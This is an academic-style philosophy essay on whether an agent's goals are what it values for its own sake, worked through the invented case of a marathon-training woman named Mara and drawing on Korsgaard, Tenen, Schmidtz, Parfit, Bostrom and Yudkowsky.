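# What Makes Something an Agent's Goal: Intrinsic Valuing, Informed Valuing, and What Is Valuable Without Being Valued

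## What is being asked when we ask for an agent's goals?

A goal is an end at which an agent aims, such as good health, a finished bridge or a rival's defeat. People ascribe goals to one another, to animals, and to some firms and machines, but philosophers have no agreed account of what makes something a goal. On one view, an agent's goals are the things it values for their own sake. Other philosophers identify goals with what the agent intends, or with what its behaviour is directed at. On a further view, an agent's goals are what it would value to a significant degree if it knew all the relevant facts, whatever its present state of mind. These views coincide in many ordinary cases but differ over a pastime that someone enjoys but would never go out of their way for, or a remedy the patient has never heard of.

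A related question is whether something can be good for an agent that does not care about it. The agent may not know about it, or may know all about it and still not care. Both questions depend on a few distinctions that we tend to blur in ordinary speech.

### Agents and their attitudes

An agent is anything that has attitudes toward outcomes and acts on them. Some writers define agents by their goals instead. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), an article about the goals of AI systems, applies the word "agent" to anything usefully described as pursuing goals, and concedes in a footnote that this definition is shallow. The definition may be useful for predicting behaviour, but it cannot explain what a goal is because it takes the notion of a goal for granted. A definition based on attitudes does not assume an answer to that question.

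To value something is to have a favourable attitude toward it. Whether an agent values something is a fact about the agent's mind, just as its beliefs and moods are. Philosophers disagree about which attitude valuing is, and *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* briefly surveys their answers. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. Michael Smith took valuing something to be judging it good, and others reply that the two are different. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke without desiring to desire it, so on Lewis's account he does not value smoking. "Favourable attitude" is broader than any of these accounts and includes the craving. A reader who prefers a narrower account can substitute it, but agents will then count as valuing fewer things.

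### Valued by an agent, valuable for an agent

A thing is valuable for an agent when it is good or useful for that agent, whatever the agent's attitude toward it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of penicillin before anyone discovered its powers. It would have been very useful to a man with an infected wound in 1500, although he had no attitude toward it. An agent can also value what is not valuable for it. In Langton's examples, a child values a tattered teddy bear that has no value, and a miser values money for its own sake although money is good only for what it brings.

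"Good for someone" also differs from plain "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) treats "it is good for him to talk to her" as a claim about one man's welfare, and "it is good that you came" as a claim about goodness simpliciter, or goodness without a "for". According to the encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), one can grant that being healthy is good for a villain and still deny, because of his villainy, that it is a good thing. Similarly, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard writes in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to earn his living as an assassin, but no one has to train him to have them.

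Korsgaard holds the stronger thesis that nothing is good unless it is good for someone, which makes goodness a relation between a thing and a creature. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped much of the later debate, thought almost the opposite and could make little sense of "good for". We can ask about an agent's goals without settling this dispute. We need to assume only that some things are good or useful for an agent, which leaves open whether anyone else should promote them.

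Being useful is different from being good for its own sake. Penicillin is useful because it leads to health, and health may be good for a person even if it leads to nothing further. Theories of welfare are attempts to identify what is good for a person in this second way, and on some of them, this depends on the person's attitudes.

### For its own sake and as a means

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value gives the example of someone asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that helping satisfies their needs, which is good because it gives them pleasure. If the person keeps asking why, the answer at some point has to be that the thing just is good.

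That chain concerns goodness, but an agent's attitudes can form a similar one. A woman wants money because she wants a house near a decent school, and she wants the school because she wants her daughter to do well. If she wants that for the sake of nothing further, the chain stops there. She then values her daughter's flourishing intrinsically, that is, for its own sake. She values the money instrumentally, because it helps bring about something else she values.

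Some philosophers, including Monroe Beardsley, reject the argument about goodness. Beardsley denied that derivative value must come from something with underived value, and argued that all value is extrinsic, meaning that a thing has value only through its relation to something else. His denial has less force against the claim about attitudes, which requires only that some agents want some things without wanting them for the sake of anything further, as the child seems to want the bear.

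Tenen points out in an article in *The Journal of Ethics* that a person can value one thing both for its own sake and for the sake of other things. Someone who loves cooking, for example, also cooks in order to eat. The useful question is then how much they would still favour cooking if it had no further effects.

An agent can also value a thing in neither of these two ways. Langton describes a man named Rudolph who values his wedding ring for the sake of its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, even if it sometimes reminds him of his wife. Langton concludes that instrumental valuing is only one kind of extrinsic valuing, which is valuing a thing for the sake of something else.

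Writers call the goals at the end of the chain "final", "terminal", "ultimate" or "as an end", and their definitions differ in small but important ways. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an agent's final goals as the ends the agent values for their own sake. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, part of the same debate about artificial agents, one contributor defines a terminal goal as one the agent pursues for its own sake. A farmer may value a mild spring but do nothing to bring one about, so a list of what an agent values can differ from a list of what it pursues.

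### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has a second use. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers had treated two different contrasts as one. The first is between ends and means, or between what people value for its own sake and what they value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. Strictly, "intrinsic" belongs to the second contrast, where its opposite is "extrinsic", while "instrumental" belongs to the first.

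Before Korsgaard, most philosophers assumed that valuing a thing for its own sake just is valuing it for the properties it has in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, test this assumption on a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They define an object's internal properties as those it has without regard to anything outside it. These include its relations to its own parts, so having four seats is an internal property of a car. Having belonged to Diana is not an internal property of the dress, because it relates the dress to someone else. Admirers seem to value the dress for its own sake, yet a perfect copy would have the same cut, cloth and colour and lack the one feature they care about.

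A critic may say that the admirers value the dress only as a means of connecting with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish for this connection may partly cause the attitude. They deny that this makes the attitude instrumental, because people who idolise Diana do not merely find the dress useful for some purpose. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which people would still value even if none of them could ever visit it.

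Another critic may argue that the value belongs to the state of affairs *that Diana's dress exists*, and that the link to Diana is internal to that state even though it is external to the dress. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation, because if the dress's existence matters, it matters because the dress does. They also doubt that people who cherish the dress think the world is better for containing it.

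These replies do not settle whether the dress really *has* value of this kind. Michael Zimmerman, for one, asks why a stamp's rarity should make it valuable for its own sake when its power to carry a letter does not. But it is much easier to show that people value things in this way, because some people do care about a thing for its own sake because of its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, crediting another philosopher, note that Korsgaard's own discussion does not clearly distinguish "valued" from "valuable".

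They find a further ambiguity in her talk of a "source" of value. The word could refer to the features for which a thing has value, or to whatever makes those features count. In chess, the position of the pieces determines whether a move is legal, and the conventions of the game explain why the position has that effect. A desire might play the same role for value that the conventions play for legality. If so, an agent's wanting something could make it good without being the agent's reason for wanting it. For example, a person's reason for wanting to be healthy is not usually that she wants to be.

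From here on, "intrinsic" means only "for its own sake". An agent can value something intrinsically because of the thing's internal properties or because of its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value uses the word in the same way because of tradition, and adds that this usage should not prejudge whether such value depends on internal properties alone.

### What the notion of a goal is for

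People use goals to explain and predict what agents do. In Donald Davidson's model of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an explanation takes the form of an argument with two premises, one giving the agent's goal and the other giving the agent's view of how to attain it. For example, a man is walking up the north road because he wants to catch a train and thinks the station is to the north.

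The same pattern applies to unfamiliar agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an artificial agent that Park and colleagues built around a language model. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to the paper, its behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party.

*Aligned with Whom?* claims that a complete specification of an agent's goals in a given environment also specifies its actions, apart from ties, and that an observer can reason back from the actions to the goals. Inferring goals from actions is less secure than inferring actions from goals, because beliefs can vary along with goals. The man on the north road would look the same to an observer whether he wanted to reach the station and thought it lay north, or wanted to reach the castle and knew it lay north.

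A goal also sets a standard for an agent's actions. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, describes a common assumption in artificial intelligence and robotics that an agent has a fixed goal and that others judge whether its actions are appropriate by reference to that goal. By that standard, the man on the north road is doing badly if the station lies to the south, even if his mistake fully explains why he is walking north.

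The standard covers success, or whether the agent gets what it aimed at, and reasons, which concern what the agent ought to do given that aim. An agent can succeed by luck, as when a man takes the wrong road but meets a friend who drives him to his destination.

Philosophers disagree about whether a goal gives an agent reasons simply by being the agent's goal. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote a passage in which Korsgaard holds that when a person wills an end, the end gains normative status for that person, so that the willing can itself be a reason. They side with John Broome, who rejects this. If Broome is right, a goal can determine what would count as success for the agent without giving the agent any reason to succeed.

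Explaining an agent's conduct and setting a standard for it require different information whenever the agent is wrong about something. If a man walks toward where he mistakenly thinks the station is, his belief explains the walk, but we need to know where the station actually is to judge it. A definition of "goal" could therefore work well for explaining conduct and badly for assessing it, or the reverse.

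### How cases test a criterion

A criterion for goals has the form "something is an agent's goal if and only if it meets a certain condition". This means that everything that meets the condition is a goal and every goal meets the condition. One clear counterexample to either claim is enough to refute the criterion. A criterion is *too weak* when it counts as goals things that are not goals, and *too strong* when it leaves out things that are.

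A criterion for goals can be both too weak and too strong. One example is the criterion that an agent's goals are whatever the agent thinks about every day. This is too weak because a commuter thinks about traffic every day without having it as a goal. It is also too strong, since a woman may save for her retirement for thirty years and hardly think about it between payments.

Philosophers have tested definitions of value in this way. Many have proposed that a thing is intrinsically good if and only if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value describes an objection to each half of this definition. In the first, an evil demon threatens a person with severe suffering unless the person values him for his own sake. It then seems fitting to value the demon, who is plainly not good, so the definition looks too weak. In the second, Krister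 Bykvist considers a state of affairs in which there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome their happiness. That state may well be good, but it would no longer obtain if anyone welcomed it. If welcoming is the fitting response, nobody can respond as the definition requires, so the definition looks too strong.

Some defenders of the definition said that the demon gives the wrong kind of reason for valuing him. Others could limit the definition to attitudes that an agent can have towards a state whether or not it obtains. A counterexample depends on a judgement about the case, and a defender can always reject that judgement, though this has drawbacks. For goals, the judgements come from ordinary usage and from the two uses of the concept just described. If calling something a goal neither helps to explain what an agent does nor bears on how well the agent is doing, that counts against calling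 it one.

### The case of Mara

We can test the criteria on an invented agent, Mara. She values her health for its own sake, at 100. She is training for a marathon only because she believes that the training raises her chance of being healthy by 0.3, but it actually lowers that chance by 0.1. She also values birdsong for its own sake, but only at 0.5. A supplement she has never thought of would raise her chance of being healthy by 0.2. She values close friendship at 0, and still would if she were fully informed.

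The numbers measure the strength of Mara's favourable attitude on a single scale. Only their ratios matter, so the numbers mean that she values health two hundred times as much as birdsong. Strictly, she values the state of *being healthy* at 100, since a goal is something that can come about.

The value of a means follows from a standard assumption about rational choice. As *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) formulates it, an uncertain rational agent chooses the action that maximises the expected value of its utility function, which gives each possible state a score. Suppose Mara's utility function gives being healthy a score of 100 and not being healthy a score of 0, and let *p* be her chance of health if she does nothing new. Her expected score is then 100*p*. A means that changes her chance by *d* changes her expected score to 100(*p* + *d*), so its derived value is 100*d*, whatever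 *p* is. We can calculate this value from either what Mara believes *d* to be or what *d* really is.

| | Value for its own sake | Change in chance of health, as Mara believes | Derived value on her beliefs | True change in chance of health | Derived value on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Marathon training | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | −0.1 | −0.1 × 100 = −10 |
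| Birdsong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The supplement | no attitude | no belief | none | +0.2 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Close friendship | 0 (also with full information) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in different rows can't simply be added, because adding the derived 30 to the 100 for health would count her health twice, and the effects of two means might overlap if she took up both. The table also omits effort, cost and any effects on things other than health.

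The true changes are changes in *chances*. Mara may train for the marathon and stay well, or take the supplement and still fall ill. For her, full information therefore means knowing the true chances, but not the outcomes. Knowing the outcome would change the figures, turning the supplement's 20 into 100 if taking it made the difference between sickness and health, and into 0 if her health would have been the same either way.

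The friendship and supplement rows differ because Mara knows what friendship is and is indifferent to it, whereas she has no attitude toward the supplement because she has never thought about it. By stipulation, close friendship does not affect Mara's health, though real friendships may well affect people's health. So if close friendship is good for her, it is not good as a means to health.

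## Are an agent's goals the things it values for their own sake?

According to the intrinsic-value criterion, something is an agent's goal if and only if the agent values it intrinsically. By this criterion, Mara's only goals are health and birdsong. She values marathon training only for the health she expects from it, has never thought of the supplement, and is indifferent to close friendship, so none of these is her goal.

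### The case for the criterion

If someone keeps asking Mara why she is out running in the rain, her answers end with her health. Aristotle thought that such questions must end somewhere. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* passage that opens Hardie's *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), he argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Under the intrinsic-value criterion, an agent's goals are the final answers to such questions.

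Hardie takes Aristotle to hold that everyone has, or should have, a single end, but the argument doesn't establish this, because different chains of questions could stop at different places. The argument also assumes that a chain cannot turn back on itself. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, tentatively allows that it can, and gives the example of a farmer who values himself partly for the sake of tending his fields, and values tending the fields partly because it feeds him. Tenen grants that it might be irrational to value things for the sake of others without valuing anything for its own sake, but people can have irrational attitudes. By the intrinsic-value criterion, an agent whose attitudes formed a closed circle would have no goals, even if it worked hard for the things it valued.

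A second argument for the criterion is that it separates ends from means. In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes a person who wants chocolate from the supermarket. They have to drive there, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person no longer has a reason to take the keys or drive there, but they still want chocolate and order a chocolate pizza by telephone. Wanting chocolate explains what they do both before and after the news, but wanting the keys does not. Similarly, Mara would presumably stop training if she learned that it harms her health, but she would value health as much as before.

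The criterion also fits a standard model of rational choice. Yudkowsky first tries to define terminal values in words, as things that are desirable without regard to their further consequences. He then notices a difficulty. He would want to save his sister's life for its own sake, but not if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so even this wish seems to depend on consequences. His solution is to set up a formal decision system with a utility function over outcomes and a table of the chances of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action *A* is then

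EU(*A*) = sum over all outcomes *O* of U(*O*) × P(*O* given *A*).

Suppose his sister has pneumonia, and outcomes score 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. If her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. The action's value depends only on the scores of its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The black hole is no longer a problem, because "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a separate outcome with its own very low score.

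In this model, terminal values are whatever the utility function rewards. There are no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear only when a planner represents intermediate events and finds it efficient to look first for a state that usually leads to the desired outcome, and then for an action that leads to that state. Yudkowsky regards them as a computational shortcut that a planner should discard when the usual connection fails. For example, someone who wants to get into a car to drive to the shop would not rip off the door with a steam shovel, because that would get them into the car but break the usual connection between being in it and being able to drive it to the shop.

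Yudkowsky also uses the model against the view that everyone is ultimately selfish. In his example, a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and a philosopher insists that she did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky thinks the philosopher has confused the expected utility of her action with the utility of an outcome. Her mental state caused her to act, but the outcome she steered toward was her son's survival. A criterion for goals should count his survival as her goal, and the intrinsic-value criterion does.

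However, goals correspond less closely to utilities than this suggests. A utility function scores complete outcomes, whereas a goal is normally one feature of an outcome. Pollock points out in *Evaluative Cognition* that a planner has no use for goals if it scores every possible state of the world and searches for the best course through them. He adds that no real agent could plan like this. Even if only 300 features of the world mattered and each had two possible values, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. An agent can avoid scoring every state by storing values for simple features and adding them when the features occur together. On Pollock's figures, 150 features that matter would then need only about 300 stored entries.

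Adding works only if the features do not affect each other's value. Pollock's example of an exception is vanilla ice cream, which is worth much less to someone who has to eat a dill pickle first. An agent can record a few such exceptions, and if its utility function is otherwise a sum, we can identify its intrinsic values from the terms. But if nearly all the features interact, there may be no fact about which ones the agent values for their own sake, even though its utility function is definite.

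Much of the writing on artificial agents relies on this idea of a goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His claim is plausible for final goals but not for means, because an agent that reasons better will drop means that do not work. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information, and he exempts subgoals from his further argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals from change. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls final goals "terminal".

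### What valuing for its own sake consists in

The criterion is only as clear as the idea of valuing something for its own sake. Tenen calls this "final" valuing, and valuing something for the sake of other things "non-final" valuing. He looks for a way to distinguish them that does not settle in advance what people can value finally, and he rejects several familiar proposals.

Like Princess Diana's dress, family heirlooms count against the proposal that final valuing does not depend on a thing's connection to anything else. A cyclist may value a racing bike for its own sake because of the sleek, aerodynamic design that makes it fast, which counts against a second proposal, that final valuing cannot rest on a belief about a thing's usefulness.

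Gerald Gaus proposed that to value a thing for its own sake is to be disposed to feel positive emotion toward it, whereas to value it purely as a means is to judge it an efficient or necessary means. Tenen replies that people also have feelings about things they value only as means. A driver whose car breaks down just after a repair may slam the bonnet and scowl at the car, even if there is another one at home. Tenen also denies that people treat only what they value for its own sake as irreplaceable. In one example, Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. She values the ring only because it gives her partner joy, yet no other ring would do. People can also treat something they value for its own sake as replaceable. Someone may value hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it again a few minutes later.

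These cases show that a person can feel strongly about a thing, or refuse to accept substitutes for it, without valuing it for its own sake. So on the intrinsic-value criterion, an observer can't conclude from either response that the thing is one of the person's goals.

On Tenen's own account, valuing something involves being prone to see reasons to protect it, seek it out, share it or respond to it in other ways typical of valuing. When a person values a thing non-finally, they are prone to see those reasons because they want the thing to contribute to something else, by causing it or being part of it. When a person values a thing finally, or for its own sake, at least some of the reasons they are prone to see do not depend on such a desire. For example, someone who values the pleasure of drinking coffee for its own sake sees the pleasure itself, and not only the lift it gives their mood,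 as a reason to make a cup.

Non-final valuing therefore requires both a desire and a readiness to treat that desire as a reason. A window shopper may long to use the things on display without seeing this as a reason to buy them. Tenen denies that such a person values them for the sake of using them. A student may judge that it would be best to study for an exam in the library tonight, but have no desire to and be set on going to a party. Tenen also denies that this student values the library for the sake of the exam.

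Mara values her training, but not for its own sake, because every reason she sees for it depends on her desire to be healthy. If she came to see the pleasure of a long run as a reason in its own right, she would also value running for its own sake, and the 0 she gives it on that measure would have to rise.

A criterion for goals that uses Tenen's account of valuing may exclude the goals of animals and very young children. He thinks they have at most an early, incomplete form of non-final valuing, and he takes final valuing to be reflective too. If only reflective valuing counts, a dog digging for a bone has no goal, and neither does a toddler reaching for a toy. Defenders of the criterion can avoid this by counting any favourable attitude as valuing. They would then keep only Tenen's distinction between attitudes that rest entirely on a wish for the thing to contribute to something else and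 attitudes that do not.

### Too weak: faint likings and idle wishes

Mara likes birdsong for its own sake, at 0.5. She enjoys hearing it but does nothing to hear more of it. By the intrinsic-value criterion, birdsong is a goal of hers, just as her health is. This seems wrong, because if the birds are quiet one spring, she has missed a small pleasure but has not failed at anything, and nobody would mention birdsong to explain how she spends her time. The same is true of many things that people faintly like for their own sake, such as the smell of rain or the pattern on a teacup.

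A defender could reply that even a faint liking can make a difference. On Mara's figures, she should be willing to give up to half a percentage point (0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005) of her chance of being healthy to be certain of hearing birdsong. If she were choosing between two otherwise identical flats, she should take the one near the trees, and birdsong would help explain her choice. Still, it is more natural to say that she took her liking for birdsong into account than that hearing it was one of her goals all along.

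Some strong wishes are also not goals. A man may wish that his grandfather had not suffered in his last illness. He wishes this for his grandfather's sake, not as a means to anything else, and it may be one of his strongest wishes. But it is not one of his goals, because nothing he does now can change what happened.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that at the end of a train journey he strongly wants a stranger he has met to succeed. He will later lose this desire, though not because he has decided that the stranger's success matters less. In another version, the stranger has a disease that people believe to be fatal, and recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it.

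Parfit uses the train journey to discuss whether desires a person has lost can still give them reasons, but the case is also a counterexample to the intrinsic-value criterion. The traveller wants the stranger to succeed for the stranger's own sake, so by the criterion the stranger's success is one of the traveller's goals until the desire fades. But if the two never meet again and the traveller can do nothing to help, it would be more accurate to say that he hopes the stranger succeeds than that he has this as a goal.

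This isn't because the desire soon fades. Parfit also writes that from age 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and that he later lost this desire too, without coming to think poetry any less worthwhile. Being a poet could easily have been his goal in those years, because he could write poems.

The expected utility model shows why the traveller's wish doesn't affect his choices. Let *w* be the strength of the wish and *q* the chance that the stranger succeeds. If nothing the traveller can do affects *q*, the wish adds the same amount, *wq*, to the expected utility of every action open to him, so it never changes which action has the highest expected utility, however large *w* is. The same is true of a wish about the past, because nothing he does now can change the past. Such a wish can explain why someone is sad or pleased, but not why they choose one action over another.

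These cases remain on Tenen's account of valuing, because he counts attitudes as well as actions among the typical responses. For example, someone who would have liked a dead grandmother's advice on a decision can see a reason to be sad that she cannot give it. Likewise, the man who regrets his grandfather's suffering can see a reason to grieve over it, and the traveller can see a reason to be glad if good news arrives.

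### Too strong: goals adopted for the sake of other things

Mara has entered a marathon, follows a training schedule and has told her friends about the race. If they asked about her goals for the year, she would probably name finishing it first. But she does not value finishing for its own sake, so the intrinsic-value criterion does not count it as one of her goals.

Both uses of the notion of a goal give us reason to count the marathon as one of her goals. We explain her early nights and long Sunday runs by saying that she wants to run a marathon. Her health alone would not explain why she runs 30 kilometres when a brisk walk would be enough. The marathon also sets a standard for her success. If she drops out halfway, she has failed at something she set out to do, even if her health is no worse for it. The marathon is an unwise goal for her because the training harms her health, but people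 often have unwise goals.

The same problem arises for a law student who wants to pass an examination only so that she can practise, and for a couple who save for a deposit only because they want a house. Probably most of the goals people list are of this kind. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching text from the University of Hong Kong, defines an end as whatever a person desires. Owning a dog can then be both someone's end and a means to the further end of having a companion. As a criterion, this is far too weak, since it counts everything a person wants, including the traveller's wish. But it reflects how easily people call something a goal when they want it for the sake of something else.

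Philosophers who study ends often speak the same way. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, defines ends as the things people actually pursue and sorts them by the reason for pursuing them. If someone runs two miles just to be out running, the run is a final end. If they run to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. If they run to get some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it.

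The criterion can exclude constitutive ends, which are parts of what an agent values for its own sake. Suppose that Mara values being healthy for its own sake and wants sound lungs only because having them is part of being healthy. On Tenen's account she values sound lungs non-finally, since contributing to a whole by being part of it counts as contributing to something else. Being healthy is therefore her goal under the criterion, but having sound lungs is not, even if she has spent a year giving up smoking.

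### Requiring a minimum strength

The obvious way to exclude birdsong is to count something as a goal only if the agent values it strongly enough. Suppose a goal must matter to the agent at least a hundredth as much as whatever matters to it most. Mara's threshold is then 1, which excludes birdsong, at 0.5, but not health. It is hard to say why the threshold should be a hundredth rather than some other fraction, and any criterion that uses a threshold has the same difficulty.

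The repair doesn't help with the marathon, since the value Mara places on it for its own sake is exactly 0. It also fixes only some of the cases in which the criterion is too weak, because Parfit's desire for the stranger's success and the man's wish about his grandfather are both strong.

A defender could require a certain kind of valuing instead of a certain amount. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang compares three people in an ice cream shop. Peta is eating an ice cream sandwich because her friends bet that she would. Peter comes every Sunday because he finds the sandwiches delicious, and he would be upset if he had to give them up. Petra studies the art and culture of desserts and sees herself as a connoisseur. Zhang doubts that Peta values the sandwiches at all and holds that only Petra values them "thickly", meaning that valuing them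 is part of who she is as an agent.

If agents had goals only through thick valuing, birdsong would not be one of Mara's goals, and the traveller's passing wish would probably not be one of his. But a man with toothache wants the pain to stop, and wants this for its own sake, though it has nothing to do with who he is. Stopping the pain is surely one of his goals. Finishing the sandwich is likewise a goal of Peta's for the next few minutes, because it will win her the bet. Requiring thick valuing would therefore exclude more goals than the original criterion does.

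Pollock's theory of planning contains a more promising condition. He takes goals to be situations that the agent values and believes will not, or may not, come about unless it intervenes. If we add that the agent must think its intervention could succeed, the condition excludes wishes about the past, as well as the stranger's success once the traveller believes there is nothing he can do. Mara's health still qualifies, since she thinks it depends partly on her. Birdsong also qualifies, because she could hang up a feeder, so the criterion would also need a minimum strength of valuing. Even then, it would not count the marathon among her goals. It would also no longer identify goals by intrinsic valuing alone, since Pollock's condition concerns what the agent believes it can bring about.

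### Counting instrumental valuing as well

To include the marathon, a defender could say that something is an agent's goal if and only if the agent values it intrinsically or instrumentally. Mara's training has a derived value of 30 given her beliefs, so it now counts as a goal, as do the law student's examination and the couple's deposit.

But this criterion also counts every small step toward anything the agent values as a goal. In Yudkowsky's example, having the car keys in one's pocket and opening the car door both become goals. For Mara, lacing up her shoes becomes a goal every time she goes for a run. One can call these things goals, but a criterion that gives a person hundreds of goals each morning is too broad to distinguish much.

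Requiring a minimum strength of valuing does not exclude trivial steps either, because a small step can have as much derived value as the project it belongs to. Suppose Mara is certain that she will train if she posts the marathon entry form and won't if she doesn't. By her estimate, posting the form then raises her chance of being healthy by 0.3, just as training does, so both have a derived value of 30. Any threshold low enough to include the training will also include posting the form. The training must therefore look like a goal and the form like a chore for some reason other than how much she values them, perhaps because she organises months of her life around the training and only a minute around the form.

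If instrumental valuing counts, an agent's goals will also include things the agent has never thought about. Tenen argues that people value the electrical wiring in their refrigerators non-finally even if they hardly ever think about it. Given what they value and their plan to keep using the refrigerator, they would want to repair the wiring, and see a reason to, if they learned that it needed repair. This may be right about valuing, but it would be odd to say that keeping the wiring in good condition is a goal of someone who has never thought about it.

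Schmidtz's account would shorten the list, because it counts a means as an instrumental end only if the agent still has to do something to secure it. If Bob needs a car to get to a concert and already has one, having a car is a means of attending the concert but not one of his ends. Schmidtz's own car is valuable to him while it is safely parked on a hill, but it becomes an "item to pursue" only if the brake fails. The rule also excludes working refrigerator wiring, but it keeps the car keys and the entry form, since the driver still has to pick up the keys and Mara still has to post the form.

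### Final goals and subordinate goals

Another response is to distinguish final goals from subordinate ones, rather than ask whether something is a goal without qualification. A thing is a *final* goal of an agent if and only if the agent values it intrinsically. It is a *subordinate* goal, relative to some other goal, if and only if the agent values it because it helps bring about that other goal. Mara's health is then a final goal, the marathon is subordinate to her health, and posting the entry form is subordinate to the marathon.

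This is close to how many writers already talk. Bostrom writes of "instrumental goals" and "subgoals" as well as final ones, and gives filing a tax return as an instrumental goal that most people share. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instrumental goals last in a well-functioning mind only as long as they are useful. The relativised criterion explains why, because if Mara stopped caring about her health, the marathon would have nothing to be subordinate to.

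The scheme still contains many trivial goals, but each goal's position in the chain now shows how minor it is. Mara's nearest goal in looking for a stamp is to post the form, and the goals further up the chain explain her search more fully. The structure is not always a neat pyramid. Tenen suspects that valuing A for the sake of B, and B for the sake of C, does not always mean valuing A for the sake of C. A clerk might file a form because the procedure requires it, and follow the procedure for the sake of the patients it protects, without ever connecting the form with the patients.

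Relativising does little about the cases in which the original criterion was too weak. Birdsong is still a final goal of Mara's, and the stranger's success is still one of the traveller's. Relativising also leaves us without a single answer to what a goal is, because "final goal" and "subordinate goal" have separate definitions that share only the requirement that the agent value the thing in some way.

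### Ends that are also means

The terms "final" and "subordinate" can suggest that every goal is one or the other. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009, first published in 1992) begins with a familiar picture of this kind, in which an end that people desire only as a means to a further end is merely "intermediate or subordinate". Frankfurt argues that final ends are useful too, because having them serves an important need. A person with nothing to pursue for its own sake would have no purposeful activity to give life meaning.

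Schmidtz explains how someone could adopt a final end for a reason like this. Kate, a teenager, wants to settle on a career but does not know what she wants to do with her life. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

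Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery as a means of having a career without also pursuing it as a means of having one, because reasons for choosing an end can differ from reasons for pursuing it. A writer may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university post, and still want to write after he retires. Schmidtz adds that the two kinds of case differ in what happens when the further end disappears. If Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige and then stops caring about prestige, she no longer has grounds for being a surgeon. Her teenage goal of settling on a career also disappears once she has settled on one, but she still has her reason for being a surgeon.

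Kate's career also shows why the relativised criterion must depend on what the agent values now. She took up surgery as a means to another end, and a biographer might describe it as her way of finding a career. If she now values it for its own sake, it is a final goal, whatever led her to it.

A goal can be final and subordinate at the same time. Schmidtz may run two miles both because he enjoys being out running and because it keeps him healthy. He also says that people begin with an instinct to survive and seek survival for its own sake, but as they find things to live for, they come to need survival for the sake of those things as well.

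*The Paradox of the End* goes further, arguing that people get happiness and meaning from striving toward their ends and lose both when they succeed, so the striving is really the end and what they strive for is a means to it. This does not follow in every case. As Schmidtz observes, people get happiness from pursuing things they care about independently, and if they did not care about those things, they would have no reason to be happy about achieving them. A surgeon may need patients to have a meaningful life, but she also wants the patient on the table to recover, and she would want this even if the recovery took no effort from her.

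### "Goal" as a technical term

A defender of the original criterion may answer that these objections don't apply, because "goal" is a technical term for what Bostrom calls a final goal and Yudkowsky calls a terminal value, and was never meant to cover marathons and examinations. This sense of the word is useful for some purposes, such as predicting what an agent would do in very different circumstances or after learning a great deal. Such predictions should start from what the agent values for its own sake, because its means will change with its beliefs. Birdsong is also less of a problem for the criterion on this reading. It has a small weight in Mara's utility function, so a complete description of her values would have to include it.

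The reply turns the criterion into a stipulation, so ordinary judgements about the marathon or any other case can no longer count for or against it. The regress argument shows at most that agents who have goals have some final ones, not that all their goals are final. Even people who use the technical sense need another term for Mara's marathon, and they usually choose "instrumental goal", which still describes it as a goal.

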